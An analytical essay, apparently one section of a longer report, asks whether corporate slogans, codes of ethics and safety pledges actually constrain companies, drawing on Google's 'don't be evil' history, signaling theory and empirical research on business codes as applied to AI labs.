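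The slogan did not stop Google from starting Dragonfly, and neither Pichai nor the other executive credited it with ending the project. Other pressures might have been enough. About 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest, and Vice President Mike Pence publicly called on Google to drop the project. The Intercept also reported that the team had lost a key source of data because of a clash with Google's own privacy staff. The employees appealed to Google's values, but in an open letter that November they also cited its 2010 stand against Chinese censorship, a concrete precedent that was harder to reinterpret than a slogan.

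### The engineers who took the slogan literally

In 2019 three Google software engineers, Rebecca Rivers, Sophie Waldman and Paul Duke, organized colleagues against working for US Customs and Border Protection. Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing* reports that they had found data in internal documents indicating that Google meant to seek contracts with the agency. They circulated a petition asking the company to publicly rule out such work.

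That November Google fired all three, along with a fourth engineer, Laurence Berland. It accused them of "clear and repeated violations" of its data-security policies, which barred staff from searching for certain "need to know" documents. The engineers denied leaking anything and said the information had been open to every employee. Duke argued Google was using an apparently neutral policy against people it disliked.

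Two legal disputes followed, the first over labor law. Within days, a union, the Communications Workers of America, filed a federal charge, as Silicon UK's *Google Settles Lawsuit With Fired Engineers* recounts. The National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to organize, issued a complaint in 2020 over the firing of two workers. It first dismissed three other workers' claims, then revived them after President Biden replaced its general counsel. At the trial, which began in August 2021, a lawyer for Google argued that employees have no right to protest the company's clients. Berland settled separately that September, as Eidelson (2021) reported in *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism*.

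The second dispute was about the slogan itself. On 29 November 2021 Rivers, Waldman and Duke sued Google in a California court for breach of contract. They had signed conduct rules that included "don't be evil", and Google could fire people who broke them. Their lawyer, Laurie Burgess, argued that the phrase must therefore mean something, and that juries routinely interpret vague contract terms. On this view, the three had done what their contract required when they objected to the border work, and Google had punished them for it.

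ABA Journal's *Google violated its 'don’t be evil' code* lists the engineers' other claims. They alleged that Google had breached its duty of good faith and violated California public policy, and that they had relied on its promise to their detriment. They also accused the company of slandering one of them by suggesting that she had shared confidential documents with the media.

Burgess's argument is cleverer than it may sound, because it uses Google's power to enforce the code as evidence that the slogan has content. But a duty to speak up does not obviously permit employees to search for restricted files. The current code also contains rules on "Need to Know" information and directs concerns to managers, human resources, an ethics office or a helpline. Its ban on retaliation protects people who report a possible violation or take part in an investigation, and a petition among colleagues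 may not count as either. A jury might well have spent more time on why Google fired the engineers than on the meaning of "evil".

The three withdrew the suit on 17 March 2022, and Vice first reported a settlement four days later. The terms are secret, and none of the fired engineers got their jobs back. Google said it was pleased to avoid years of litigation and stood by its security policies. Style Magazine's *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing* confirms that the deal ended both disputes, so no court ruled on whether the slogan was a binding term.

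The settlement is weak evidence that Google feared such a ruling, because the labor case was putting it under heavier pressure. A judge had ordered the company to hand over documents about Project Vivian, an anti-union campaign that one of Google's lawyers described as a way to convince employees "that unions suck". Burgess said that Google's chief legal officer was also due to be cross-examined.

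### Too vague to forbid anything?

Google's decisions on China support the view that the slogan was too vague to forbid anything, because the company could enter the country and later leave without contradicting it.

The motto's vagueness may also have let employees challenge a manager on almost any subject. The best evidence is a story Schmidt told on an NPR quiz show in 2013. When he joined Google, he thought "don't be evil" was "the stupidest rule ever". Then, in a meeting about a planned advertising product, an engineer objected that it was evil, and Google eventually cancelled it. The motto predated the decision, the engineer read it as ruling the product out, and the company presumably gave up some revenue. But this is one anecdote from an executive who had good reason to like it, and the product might have failed anyway.

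People outside Google used the phrase in the same way. McCaffrey complained that it became a way to attack the company, and Elliot Schrage, who ran communications and policy from 2005 to 2008, called it "a millstone around my neck". But *Microsoft's New Motto* (Techdirt, 2006) praised the motto less for guiding Google than for helping others keep the company in line.

Some insiders agreed. In *Why Googlers should read Anil Dash's post*, Cutts discussed a public letter asking Google to encrypt more of its services, even though Gmail already offered more encryption than other large email providers. He admitted that such criticism could be frustrating, but thought the high standard helped keep Google on track.

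Employees could apply "don't be evil" to issues that a precise rule would not have covered. In November 2018, employees walked out over Google's handling of sexual misconduct allegations, some of them with "Don't be evil" on their signs. The founders' promise about paid search results would have been no use to them. Journalists still use the phrase too. When a Google director resigned over Pentagon contracts, Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, joked in the headline that Google could do "a little bit of evil, as a treat". In September 2026, Playboy's *Google’s Founders Said No Evil. 22 Years Later, What Happened?* (2026) revisited the magazine's old interview to examine what had changed.

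The motto's vagueness gave staff and critics a way to object, but managers still decided whether to listen. Google eventually dropped the product that Schmidt's engineer objected to. It later fired Rivers, Waldman and Duke, who had objected to its border work, and gave data security as the reason.

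## When is a company's statement of principle believable?

Any company could print "don't be evil" in its prospectus at no expense, as Google did, whatever it intended to do afterwards. People deciding whether to join an AI lab, buy from it or regulate it usually have to judge its principles before a hard case has tested them. Economists have modelled this kind of problem since the 1970s, and their work suggests asking whether a careless company would have published the same statement.

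### Why companies publish principles

AI principles became fashionable in the late 2010s. Ben Green's introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a journal special issue, cites an analysis of 36 prominent sets of principles, two of which were from 2014 and sixteen from 2018.

Companies have several reasons to write statements of principle. Good researchers can choose their employer, and many want work they can defend to their friends. Customers and investors want some assurance that the company won't involve them in a scandal. Managers also use principles, because a firm with thousands of staff cannot send every decision to the chief executive, and a shared rule of thumb helps people in different offices reach similar answers.

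Companies may also state principles in the hope of avoiding regulation. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) quotes Rodrigo Ochigame, who worked in the MIT Media Lab's AI ethics group and came to see talk of "ethical AI" as part of a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable limits on controversial technologies.

A careless company has almost all the same reasons to publish principles as a careful one, so the fact that a company has published them is only weak evidence that it is careful.

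### When words alone are informative

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of cheap talk. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver has to act on the sender's report. The sender faces no direct penalty for a false report, but the report can still be informative, and more so the closer the two sides' preferences are.

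In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) use a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco, to show when a statement is believable. Rayco has one demanding job and one easy job, and thinks Sally is equally likely to have high or low ability. Suppose she would be bored in the easy job if her ability is high and miserable in the demanding job if it is low. She then has no reason to lie, so Rayco can ask about her ability and believe her answer.

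Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor performance. Sally will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim and still puts the odds that she has high ability at 50-50. In a middle case, Sally wants to seem slightly more able than she is, but not so able that she gets a job she can't handle. Rayco can then believe a rough claim such as "fairly good", but not an exact score.

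The same statement from an AI lab can be informative to one reader and worthless to another. A lab that delays products for safety reviews has good reason to tell job applicants, because people who hate delays would soon leave. A regulator should give the same claim much less weight, since every lab would like the regulator to relax, whether or not it delays products. Farrell and Rabin suggest that listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it.

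### A slogan and an audited pledge

A company can back up its words by doing something expensive. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that such a signal is informative only if it costs more for senders who lack the quality they are signaling. In his example, productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and unproductive workers 1, and each unit of education costs productive workers 0.5 and unproductive workers 1. If the employer pays 2 to people with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, getting the education raises a worker's pay by 1. It would cost an unproductive worker 1.5 but costs a productive worker only 0.75, so only the productive workers get it. The employer can then tell the two groups apart, even if the education taught them nothing useful.

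A similar calculation works for AI companies. Suppose half are careful and half careless, and being thought careful is worth 10 to each. Each can publish a slogan or sign a pledge that lets outside auditors test every model and block its release until the company fixes the problems they find.

| | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being thought careful | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of a slogan | 0 | 0 |
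| Cost of the audited pledge | 4 | 15 |
| Net gain from the pledge | 6 | −5 |

Publishing a slogan costs nothing, so careful and careless firms both do it. If half of all firms are careful, then half of the firms with a slogan are careful too, and seeing the slogan gives a reader no reason to change a 50% estimate that a firm is careful.

The audited pledge costs a careful firm only 4, because the firm already runs most of the tests. A careless firm would have to build a safety team and postpone products, at a cost of 15. Only the careful firm signs, so the reader can be confident of telling from the signature whether a firm is careful.

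The pledge is informative only because its cost differs between firms. If it cost every firm 4, every firm would sign, and the reader's estimate would return to 50%. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) draws a similar distinction between environmental claims that any company can publish, such as a net-zero pledge, and claims that require action beyond the communications team, such as shutting down a coal boiler.

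*Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) points out that unequal benefits can also separate firms that face the same cost. Suppose a pledge costs every firm 8, and a reputation for care is worth 10 to a firm that sells to hospitals but only 5 to one whose owners hope to sell it within a year. Only the first firm signs. Its signature shows that it has more to gain from the reputation, but not necessarily that it is more careful.

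### When a rival catches up

Now suppose a competitor releases an equally good model. Each month of testing now loses the careful firm customers, which raises its cost of signing from 4 to 12. Signing would bring in only 10, a net loss of 2. A careful firm that has not yet signed will decline, and one that has signed will withdraw if it can do so freely. The careless firm still doesn't sign, so the reader can no longer tell the two apart, and the reader's estimate returns to 50%.

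This makes a withdrawal hard to interpret. When Anthropic loosened its safety policy as competition grew, a critic named Khlaaf said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety", according to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Khlaaf may be right, but the example shows that a sincerely careful company could make the same choice, though anyone relying on the pledge would lose its protection either way.

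Free withdrawal also weakens the pledge from the start, because a careless firm would sign if it could gain 5 from a good reputation before the first audit and then leave. A penalty of more than 5 for leaving would deter it. The same penalty would keep the careful firm in the pledge when its cost reached 12, because it would lose only 2 by staying.

Companies can create such penalties for themselves. An October 2023 brief on costly signals in AI from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes "tying hands", which means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to abandon. The brief distinguishes this from sunk costs, which are paid at the outset, such as a large investment in testing facilities. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms may also be a costly signal, since it put government business at risk.

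*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries, considers the stronger option of making the feared conduct difficult or impossible. An AI lab would come closest to this by giving an outside body an irrevocable veto over its releases.

The example simplifies a good deal. Outsiders rarely know what a lab gives up by making a pledge, and they may be unable to tell whether the lab has kept it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) therefore suggests looking at how organizations behave in their ordinary business as well as at their formal commitments. It also recommends asking how easily a company could fake a signal and whether the signal's meaning has changed over time. For example, a safety report was more informative when few labs published one.

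The example understates how believable words alone can be, though, because it leaves out reputation. Spence deliberately studied job seekers, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. AI labs repeatedly release models to much the same audience, so if a lab is caught in one lie, that audience may not believe its next statement.

### Policies that staff don't follow

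Even a detailed policy may have little to do with how a company works. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt the policies society expects of them, whether or not those policies work, because doing so brings legitimacy, and with it money and a better chance of survival. But general policies often fit particular jobs badly, so an organization would become less efficient if it enforced them strictly and lose support if it openly dropped them. Many organizations avoid this choice by decoupling, which means keeping the formal policy while staff work by other rules.

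Meyer and Rowan expected organizations whose policies are decoupled from their practice to have vague goals, little information about results and mostly ceremonial inspections. Their examples include hospitals that avoid collecting data on cure rates. An AI lab might similarly report how many safety tests it ran but not how many releases it changed because of them. Car makers have less room to separate policy from practice than AI labs do, because customers and governments can inspect each car. Outsiders can test a released AI model, but they usually can't see unreleased models or the meetings where releases are approved.

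Decoupling does not require bad intentions. Meyer and Rowan insisted that the good faith it produces is "in no way fraudulent", because committed staff often work informally to make things turn out well. So a lab might neglect its written policy and still be careful, but outsiders would then be relying on particular employees, who may leave.

### Ethics washing and its critics

Ethics washing is more deliberate. Green defines it as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would require real concessions.

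Elettra Bietti, another contributor to *Technology Ethics in Action*, gives the example of Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that rules on disputed posts. She accepts that the board may bring some transparency, but argues that it also shields Facebook from courts and legislators, and that by drawing attention to individual posts it leaves the company free to design its News Feed algorithms as it likes. She also recounts that after the European Commission's expert group on AI had spent months discussing which uses of AI to rule out, corporate members insisted that the words "red lines" could not appear in the document.

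Bietti thinks the underlying problem is that companies control their in-house ethicists. The ethicists depend on the company for money and on senior managers for approval, so they are badly placed to confront serious misconduct. She objects even to sincere and partly useful programs if the company presents them as a cure-all and runs them mainly for its own benefit. This seems too strict, because a review that stops a dangerous release is worth having even if the company also gets good publicity from it.

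Bietti is almost as critical of people who dismiss ethics altogether, which she calls "ethics bashing". The human rights expert Philip Alston, for example, joked at a 2018 conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics". Bietti replies that people cannot write or interpret laws without making moral judgements, and that taking ethics seriously would lead to demands for effective laws and outside checks.

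She is probably right about philosophy, but her opponents have a practical point. A company can choose whichever of the many available lists of principles restricts it least, and better moral reasoning among academics won't prevent that. But a weak list alone doesn't show that the company intends to deceive. The charge of ethics washing is strongest when a company has used its principles to resist a particular rule.

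### Can good words make conduct worse?

Some psychologists have proposed an effect called moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly afterwards. If it applied to companies, a noble mission might make them behave worse.

A 2001 experiment by Monin and Miller started much of this research. Participants chose among five applicants for a job. The outstanding applicant was a Black man or a white woman for some participants, and a white man for others. Participants who had been able to choose the Black or female applicant were later more willing to say they preferred white people or men for a different job.

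The effect may be smaller than it first appeared. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015), by Blanken and colleagues, estimated it at 0.31, or about a third of a standard deviation between the groups. But published studies tended to show larger effects than unpublished ones. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, by Kuper and Bott, corrected for this using two methods. One reduced the estimate to 0.18 and the other to −0.05, which is practically zero.

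Replications have also given little support to the original findings. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated the hiring study with 932 participants and found almost no effect for race (0.02 to 0.08) and a moderate effect in the opposite direction for gender (−0.38 to −0.50).

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, may have found why the results vary so much. They pooled 115 experiments, with 21,770 participants in total, and compared those in which someone watched the participants with those in which nobody did. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 with an observer and −0.01 without one. Participants apparently relaxed after impressing other people with a good deed, but not after doing one in private.

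Companies publish their principles to an audience, so the larger figure, from the studies in which people were watched, is more relevant. But the experiments tested individuals, and other differences between the watched and unwatched studies could explain the gap. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, 2024) lists findings that good deeds tend to license bad ones when they require no sacrifice, but encourage consistency when they do. It also lists findings that thinking about one's commitment to a value encourages consistency. A mission statement requires no sacrifice but is also a commitment, so it's unclear which effect to expect. The evidence gives some reason to watch a lab closely after a well-publicized good deed, but it doesn't show that mission statements make companies behave worse.

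### How cheap words can bind

A statement of principle is easy to publish, but recruitment is one thing that may make it hard to break later. A lab that advertises its concern for safety will tend to attract people who share it, and after some years it may depend on them. If the lab then broke its promise, it could lose researchers it cannot easily replace.

Those employees can also quote the statement in an argument, as Eric Schmidt's engineer did when he called an advertising product evil. A published principle makes such an objection easier because managers have already told the public that the value matters, so the engineer does not have to persuade them that it does.

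Outsiders can accuse a company of hypocrisy if it breaks its stated principles. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places statements that carry no penalty for lying at one end of a range and provable statements at the other. In between, lying carries some penalty, so people exaggerate, but their words still convey some information. Suppose a careless firm gains 10 from claiming to be careful and would lose 20 if someone exposed it. The claim is worth making if the chance of exposure is below 50%. That chance is low for a slogan as vague as "don't be evil" and much higher for a promise to publish test results before every release.

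The risk of being called hypocrites gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. Critics may spend more time on a lab that kept half of an ambitious promise than on one that made none.

Finally, legislators and courts can turn a voluntary practice into a duty. Meyer and Rowan noted that public opinion, laws and courts' definitions of negligence help to enforce many formal policies. Under the state measures that OpenAI supports, for example, a developer could not drop its public reporting on catastrophic risks when that reporting became inconvenient. The same principles might therefore delay a law in one place and provide the wording for one in another. Most measurements of how much any of this changes conduct come from studies of codes of conduct in ordinary companies.

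### The argument for staying at the frontier

Some AI labs argue that they must build the most advanced systems in order to make them safe. OpenAI's charter makes a version of this argument when it commits the company to the cutting edge of AI capabilities. The reasoning usually goes like this:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI whatever any one lab does.
2. The world will be safer if careful developers are in the lead.
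3. A lab needs leading models to study the newest risks and to influence rivals and governments.
4. So a careful lab should stay at or near the frontier.

This argument is serious because, if the first three claims are true, a careful lab that drops out leaves the lead to someone worse. The third claim is plausible, and *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* considers how well-meaning companies might use their technological lead to set norms for others.

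The argument's weak point is the effect of the lab's own participation on the race. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% if a careless lab leads and 6% if a careful one does. Joining the race to lead it would reduce the risk by four percentage points. But another strong competitor may make everyone hurry. If the faster race raises the risk under the careful lab's leadership from 6% to 11%, the lab should have stayed out. Nobody can estimate these numbers with much confidence, and the lab has a large financial interest in the answer. The second claim also assumes that the lab is careful, which is what an outsider is trying to find out.

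The argument lets a lab reconcile almost any research decision with a safety mission. Executives can say the lab must train a larger model to keep up with rivals and sell it to pay for safety research. If the lab is already ahead, they can say it must protect its lead from less careful competitors.

Concern about less responsible actors can justify a slower release as well as a faster one. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, but gave only selected partners access to the model. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the aim was to let defenders prepare before less responsible actors had similar abilities.

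An expectation that a lab will stay behind the frontier is much easier to disappoint. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an EA Forum discussion, includes a summary of one critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models, then released models such as Claude 3 Opus that pushed the frontier. Defenders reply that Anthropic had expressed a wish but never made a firm commitment.

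The frontier argument for staying in the race could still be right, but a lab's mission statement would not be what constrains it. The argument would set a limit only if the lab specified in advance what would make it stop, such as a test result beyond which it would not continue training even with a rival ahead.

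## Do codes of ethics and value statements work in other companies?

Researchers have tested since the 1970s whether corporate codes of conduct change how people behave. On average, companies with a code seem to have slightly better conduct, but managers' behaviour appears to matter much more than the code. Much of the evidence consists of employees' own impressions.

### Seventy-nine studies that disagree

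*The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) collected 79 studies of whether company codes work. It defined codes broadly, to include formal documents ranging from detailed rules to a statement of the firm's mission. Of the studies, 35% found codes effective, 16% found a weak link with better conduct, 33% found no significant link and 14% had mixed results. One study found that a code could do harm.

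A count like this gives a classroom exercise the same weight as a survey of thousands. It may also make the evidence look more negative than it is, because a small study can easily miss a modest effect.

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measured success. In 61% of the studies, they asked people how they perceived what went on at work. Questionnaires generally gave more favourable results than other methods, especially when people judged their own company's code. In a 1980 survey, for example, 91% of managers said they were satisfied with theirs, but any who had helped to introduce the code may have been biased in its favour.

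Only four studies used reasonably objective data, such as recorded misconduct or legal actions. One of the most elaborate, by Mathews, examined civil actions that four federal agencies brought against US manufacturers between 1973 and 1980. Companies with codes did slightly better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Even good records leave the direction of cause and effect unclear. A company may write a code because regulators are already investigating it, so companies with codes will have worse records even if the codes help. A careful company may write one because its staff already behave well, and their good behavior will then be wrongly credited to the code.

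Following the same company over time helps with this problem, but few researchers had done so. Kaptein and a colleague studied Schiphol, the Dutch airport, and found that damage to company vehicles fell by 25% in the six months after the airport introduced a code. Vehicle damage is at least a measure of conduct, but many other things can change at an airport in six months, and Kaptein and Schwartz warn that early enthusiasm for a code often fades.

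Many researchers also ignored what the codes said. One study tested whether codes improved diversity without checking whether the codes mentioned diversity. Kaptein and Schwartz criticize the quality of this research fairly severely, and their criticism is more persuasive because Kaptein, as a director at the consultancy KPMG, had helped more than 40 companies develop codes.

### How large is the average effect?

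Schell-Busey (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, improved on counting verdicts by converting the results of 36 studies to a common scale and averaging them, with more weight on the more precise ones. People who worked under a code, or were given one in an experiment, behaved on average 0.20 standard deviations better than people without one. If conduct follows a bell curve, the average person with a code behaves better than about 58% of people without one, compared with 50% if codes had no effect.

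The effect on what people said they would do was somewhat larger, averaging 0.28. But the three American studies averaged 0.48, while the two from other countries averaged −0.03, which is practically nothing.

In 86.5% of these studies, researchers again measured the outcome by self-report. The average effect on individual conduct was 0.18 in questionnaire studies and 0.11 in three experiments, where the margin of error included zero.

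Studies that randomly assigned people to have a code or not found an average effect of 0.49 on their moral judgements, compared with 0.08 in other studies. Perhaps codes help people recognise the right answer more than they help them act on it, but this is little more than a guess, with only three randomized studies behind each figure.

Schell-Busey included no study published after 2003. Studies from the following decade were somewhat more positive, but they measured such different outcomes that their results are hard to combine.

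### Eleven dilemmas for software developers

Few of these studies involved people who write software. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They took several from an online forum where programmers ask for advice.

Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture was based on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and saw a short version of the code. The rest learned only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

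The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers counted only the students who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that handing engineers a document will change their decisions. It is weaker evidence that codes are useless, partly because the comparison group also received a moral message. The experiment showed only that a code did no better than something close to a slogan.

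The study could also have missed a fairly large effect. On one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Other dilemmas left little room for improvement. For example, only one of the 63 students would have taken confidential data home to keep working on it. The participants also had no boss, bonus or job at stake in the experiment.

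A more encouraging side result came from a dilemma that resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software recognized official tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. When asked afterwards whether any of the dilemmas had reminded them of news stories, 19 students mentioned Volkswagen. None of those 19 had been willing to write the test-evading software, while 12 of the other 44 students had. Only one of the professionals mentioned the scandal, and 42 of 105 chose to write the software.

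The researchers did not assign knowledge of the scandal at random, so students who follow the news may also be more careful. Some may have recognized the story and realized which answer looked better. Still, McNamara and colleagues suggest that teaching developers about notorious cases could work better than a code. That fits what happened at Google, where the employees who opposed the Dragonfly search app cited the company's 2010 stand against Chinese censorship as well as its values.

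### Managers matter more than the document

In a later study, *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, Kaptein (2009) tried to find out which features of a code matter. He sent questionnaires to a panel chosen to represent Americans working in organizations with more than 200 employees, and 2,390 people replied. They reported how often in the past year they had seen or known of various kinds of misconduct, such as misleading customers or offering improper gifts. Asking about other people's conduct was sensible, since few employees will admit to their own misconduct.

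Kaptein then added features of the code to a statistical model one at a time and measured how much of the variation in reported misconduct the model explained.

| Feature added to the model | Total variation explained |
|---|---|
| Age, gender, workplace and rank only | 0.5% |
| Whether the organization has a code | 2.4% |
| How often it communicates the code | 5.1% |
| How clear and useful the communication is | 16.0% |
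| How many issues the code covers | 17.7% |
| How senior and local managers act on the code | 30.9% |

The existence of a code explained about two percentage points of the variation. Clear communication and the conduct of managers each explained far more, but frequent communication added little.

The numbers depend on the order of the rows. The content of the code appears to add under two points, but it would have added more than ten if Kaptein had entered it right after the existence of the code. This is because companies with thorough codes also tend to explain them well, and any effect these features share is counted under whichever is entered first.

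Employees reported less misconduct where managers took the code seriously, and this link was about twice as strong for local managers as for senior managers. Where local managers took the code seriously, reported misconduct was relatively low even if senior managers paid it little attention. Where both groups scored badly, none of the code's other features made a significant difference.

These results are plausible, but the measure of management has a serious weakness. Employees rated their managers on six statements, one of which was that they "would never authorize unethical or illegal conduct to meet business goals". Someone who has just watched a colleague deceive a customer with the boss's approval will disagree, so the rating partly measures the misconduct it is supposed to explain. The other statements, about reasonable targets and being approachable, describe good managers in general,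 who might keep misconduct low even without a code of ethics.

Schell-Busey found a similar pattern across five studies. Support from top management had a correlation of 0.23 with better company conduct, and enforcement had a correlation of 0.14, based on two studies. Her average effect for just having a code was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.09. But most of these figures also come from employees' ratings. When one researcher randomly varied management support in hypothetical scenarios, it made almost no difference to what people said they would do.

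Kaptein and Schwartz describe a 1982 experiment in which a company's code had little effect on participants' decisions. Participants imagined that their boss had made a large error in a report, which made a break-even project look very profitable. The boss asked them to sign the false version and destroy the real figures. One group learned that the company's code did not cover the situation, and the other that it promised amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior the truth. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%.

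The researchers concluded that codes are not very effective. Kaptein and Schwartz object that the experiment showed only that a boss has more influence than a code. Their objection is logically sound, but employees usually need a code most when their boss wants them to ignore it.

Codes of ethics seem to work better when the rest of the organization supports them. A 1994 survey by the Ethics Resource Center, the only study that found harm, linked a code alone to worse perceptions of conduct at work. It linked a code backed by training and an ethics office to better perceptions. In one experiment, codes affected decisions only when they came with punishments.

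Schell-Busey describes two experiments in which a specific code worked no better than a general one. This suggests that rewriting a vague principle in more precise language will achieve little if nobody has to act on it. A detailed safety framework could still do more than a slogan, because it can require someone to run a test before a release, whereas the codes in the experiments only gave people something to read.

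### Values that companies advertise

Codes of conduct are mostly for staff, while the values on a company's website are closer to a mission statement. For *The Value of Corporate Culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) read the websites of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, in 2011 and found that 85% had a section on their values. Innovation was the most common value, at 80%, and 70% advertised integrity. A dozen companies claimed all nine values on the researchers' list.

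Advertised values had no detectable link with a company's profitability, stock market valuation or number of class action lawsuits against it. However, customer satisfaction was higher at companies that advertised integrity. Since any company can easily claim integrity on its website, Guiso and colleagues suspect that many of these statements are empty.

They then used anonymous employee surveys from 679 companies, focusing on whether employees thought managers did what they said they would and ran the business honestly. Companies where employees agreed more strongly with both statements performed better. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived integrity went with an increase of 0.19 standard deviations in stock market value relative to assets and 0.09 standard deviations in profitability.

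Happy employees may rate their company highly on everything, so Guiso and colleagues also controlled for whether staff felt physically safe at work, which has little to do with honesty. The link with performance remained. However, the companies were not typical, because they had applied for a place on a list of the best employers.

This study's main outcomes are financial, and a company can be very profitable and behave badly, so the results don't show that advertised values have no effect on how companies behave. If a company's values led it to turn down a lucrative but harmful contract, it might look worse on these measures, and its values would appear to have failed. The study's closest measure of misconduct is lawsuits, which include only misconduct that somebody took to court.

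### The Business Roundtable's promise

A public pledge by large American companies is more useful as evidence on conduct. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, announced that companies should deliver value to all their stakeholders, including employees and communities, not only to shareholders. The original statement had 181 signatories.

*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 of the signatories with 3,961 other listed companies. Because signatories are unusually large, the study gave more weight to the other companies that most resembled them, so that the two groups matched on market value, profitability, debt, growth and several other financial measures. It then examined federal penalties for 2018, the year before the statement, and 2020, the year after it.

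In a given year, signatories were 21 percentage points more likely than comparable companies to have committed at least one recorded violation of any kind. The gap was 14 points for labor violations, which include unsafe workplaces and underpaid wages, and 11 points for environmental violations. The overall gap did not shrink after the companies signed. Signatories also spent more on lobbying and received more government subsidies, yet they scored higher than their peers on commercial ratings of social responsibility.

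Size could explain some of the gap in violations, because a retailer has far more workplaces to inspect than a software company with the same market value. Raghunandan and Rajgopal partly address this by reporting that their results hold when they match companies by number of employees instead. But signatories are also famous, so workers may be more likely to complain about them and inspectors may be more likely to visit them. Financial data cannot fully correct for that, and official records include only the violations that regulators caught.

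The lack of improvement is harder to explain by the signatories' fame, which was about the same in 2020 as in 2018. The pandemic made 2020 an unusual year, but comparing the two years before the statement with the two years after gave the same result. Raghunandan and Rajgopal acknowledge that a large company may need longer than that to change. They also cite earlier research showing that hardly any of the chief executives asked their boards for approval before signing, which suggests that few expected the statement to require much.

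Dammann and Lawrence, however, found that the signatories were slightly more likely than other companies to leave Russia in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Leaving could mean giving up sales and selling assets cheaply, so this looks like the kind of sacrifice a sincere company would make.

Fame may have contributed here too. Well-known brands faced public demands to leave Russia, and would have faced them whether or not they had signed anything in 2019. Fame could therefore explain both findings, because a famous company is more likely to be asked to join a public statement, to attract inspectors and to face a boycott. If so, the statement itself may have had no effect in either case.

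A more favorable explanation is that the statement might have influenced the few people who signed it, but no one else. Leaving Russia was a single decision that the chief executive who had signed could largely make, whereas warehouse safety depends on hundreds of supervisors who may never have heard of the Business Roundtable.

### What carries over to AI labs

If that second explanation is right, it is mildly good news for AI labs, where a handful of executives decide whether to train or release a model. A public promise might influence those decisions more than it influences everyday conduct, but only if the executives, who also have the most to gain from a successful release, took the promise seriously.

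Most research on codes is about whether employees pad their expenses, take bribes or lie to customers, which the company itself often wants to stop. With risky AI research, the greater worry is that the company wants to go ahead, and the experiment with the false report suggests that a code gives staff little help against their own managers.

Researchers who are hard to replace and joined a lab for its principles can make those principles harder for the lab to break. Few of the people in these studies had that power. Kaptein surveyed a cross-section of American workers, many of whom an employer could replace within weeks. Written principles could therefore constrain AI labs more than they constrain hotels or manufacturers. But many of these researchers own shares in their employer and would profit from a fast release. Guiso and colleagues also could not directly check whether advertised values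 attract people who share them, so we lack good evidence that researchers join labs for their principles.

Ownership may matter too. In the employee surveys, publicly traded companies scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private ones. Guiso and colleagues suggest that stock markets undervalue integrity in the short run, which tempts managers to neglect it. Integrity did not seem to drop in this way when companies with venture capital backing, which many AI labs have, went public. These are only correlations, but they are a reason to watch Anthropic's conduct after it sells shares to the public.

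The research method is the hardest part of this evidence to apply to AI companies. Researchers can study expense fraud because it happens all the time, but the harms that people fear most from AI are rare and very large. Suppose ten labs are equally risky except that five have a strict safety rule, which halves their yearly chance of a serious accident from 4% to 2%. Over five years, there is about a 60% chance that none of the labs with the rule has a serious accident, and about a 36% chance that none of the labs without it does. The accident record could easily show no difference between the two groups, even though a rule that prevented half of all accidents would be extremely valuable.

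Adding more companies would help, but only a few build the most advanced AI models. Raghunandan and Rajgopal, by contrast, could compare 141 signatories with thousands of other firms. The AI companies are also not independent, because they hire each other's staff, copy each other's policies and respond to each other's releases. If one drops a rule and its rivals follow within months, a researcher has one event to study rather than several.

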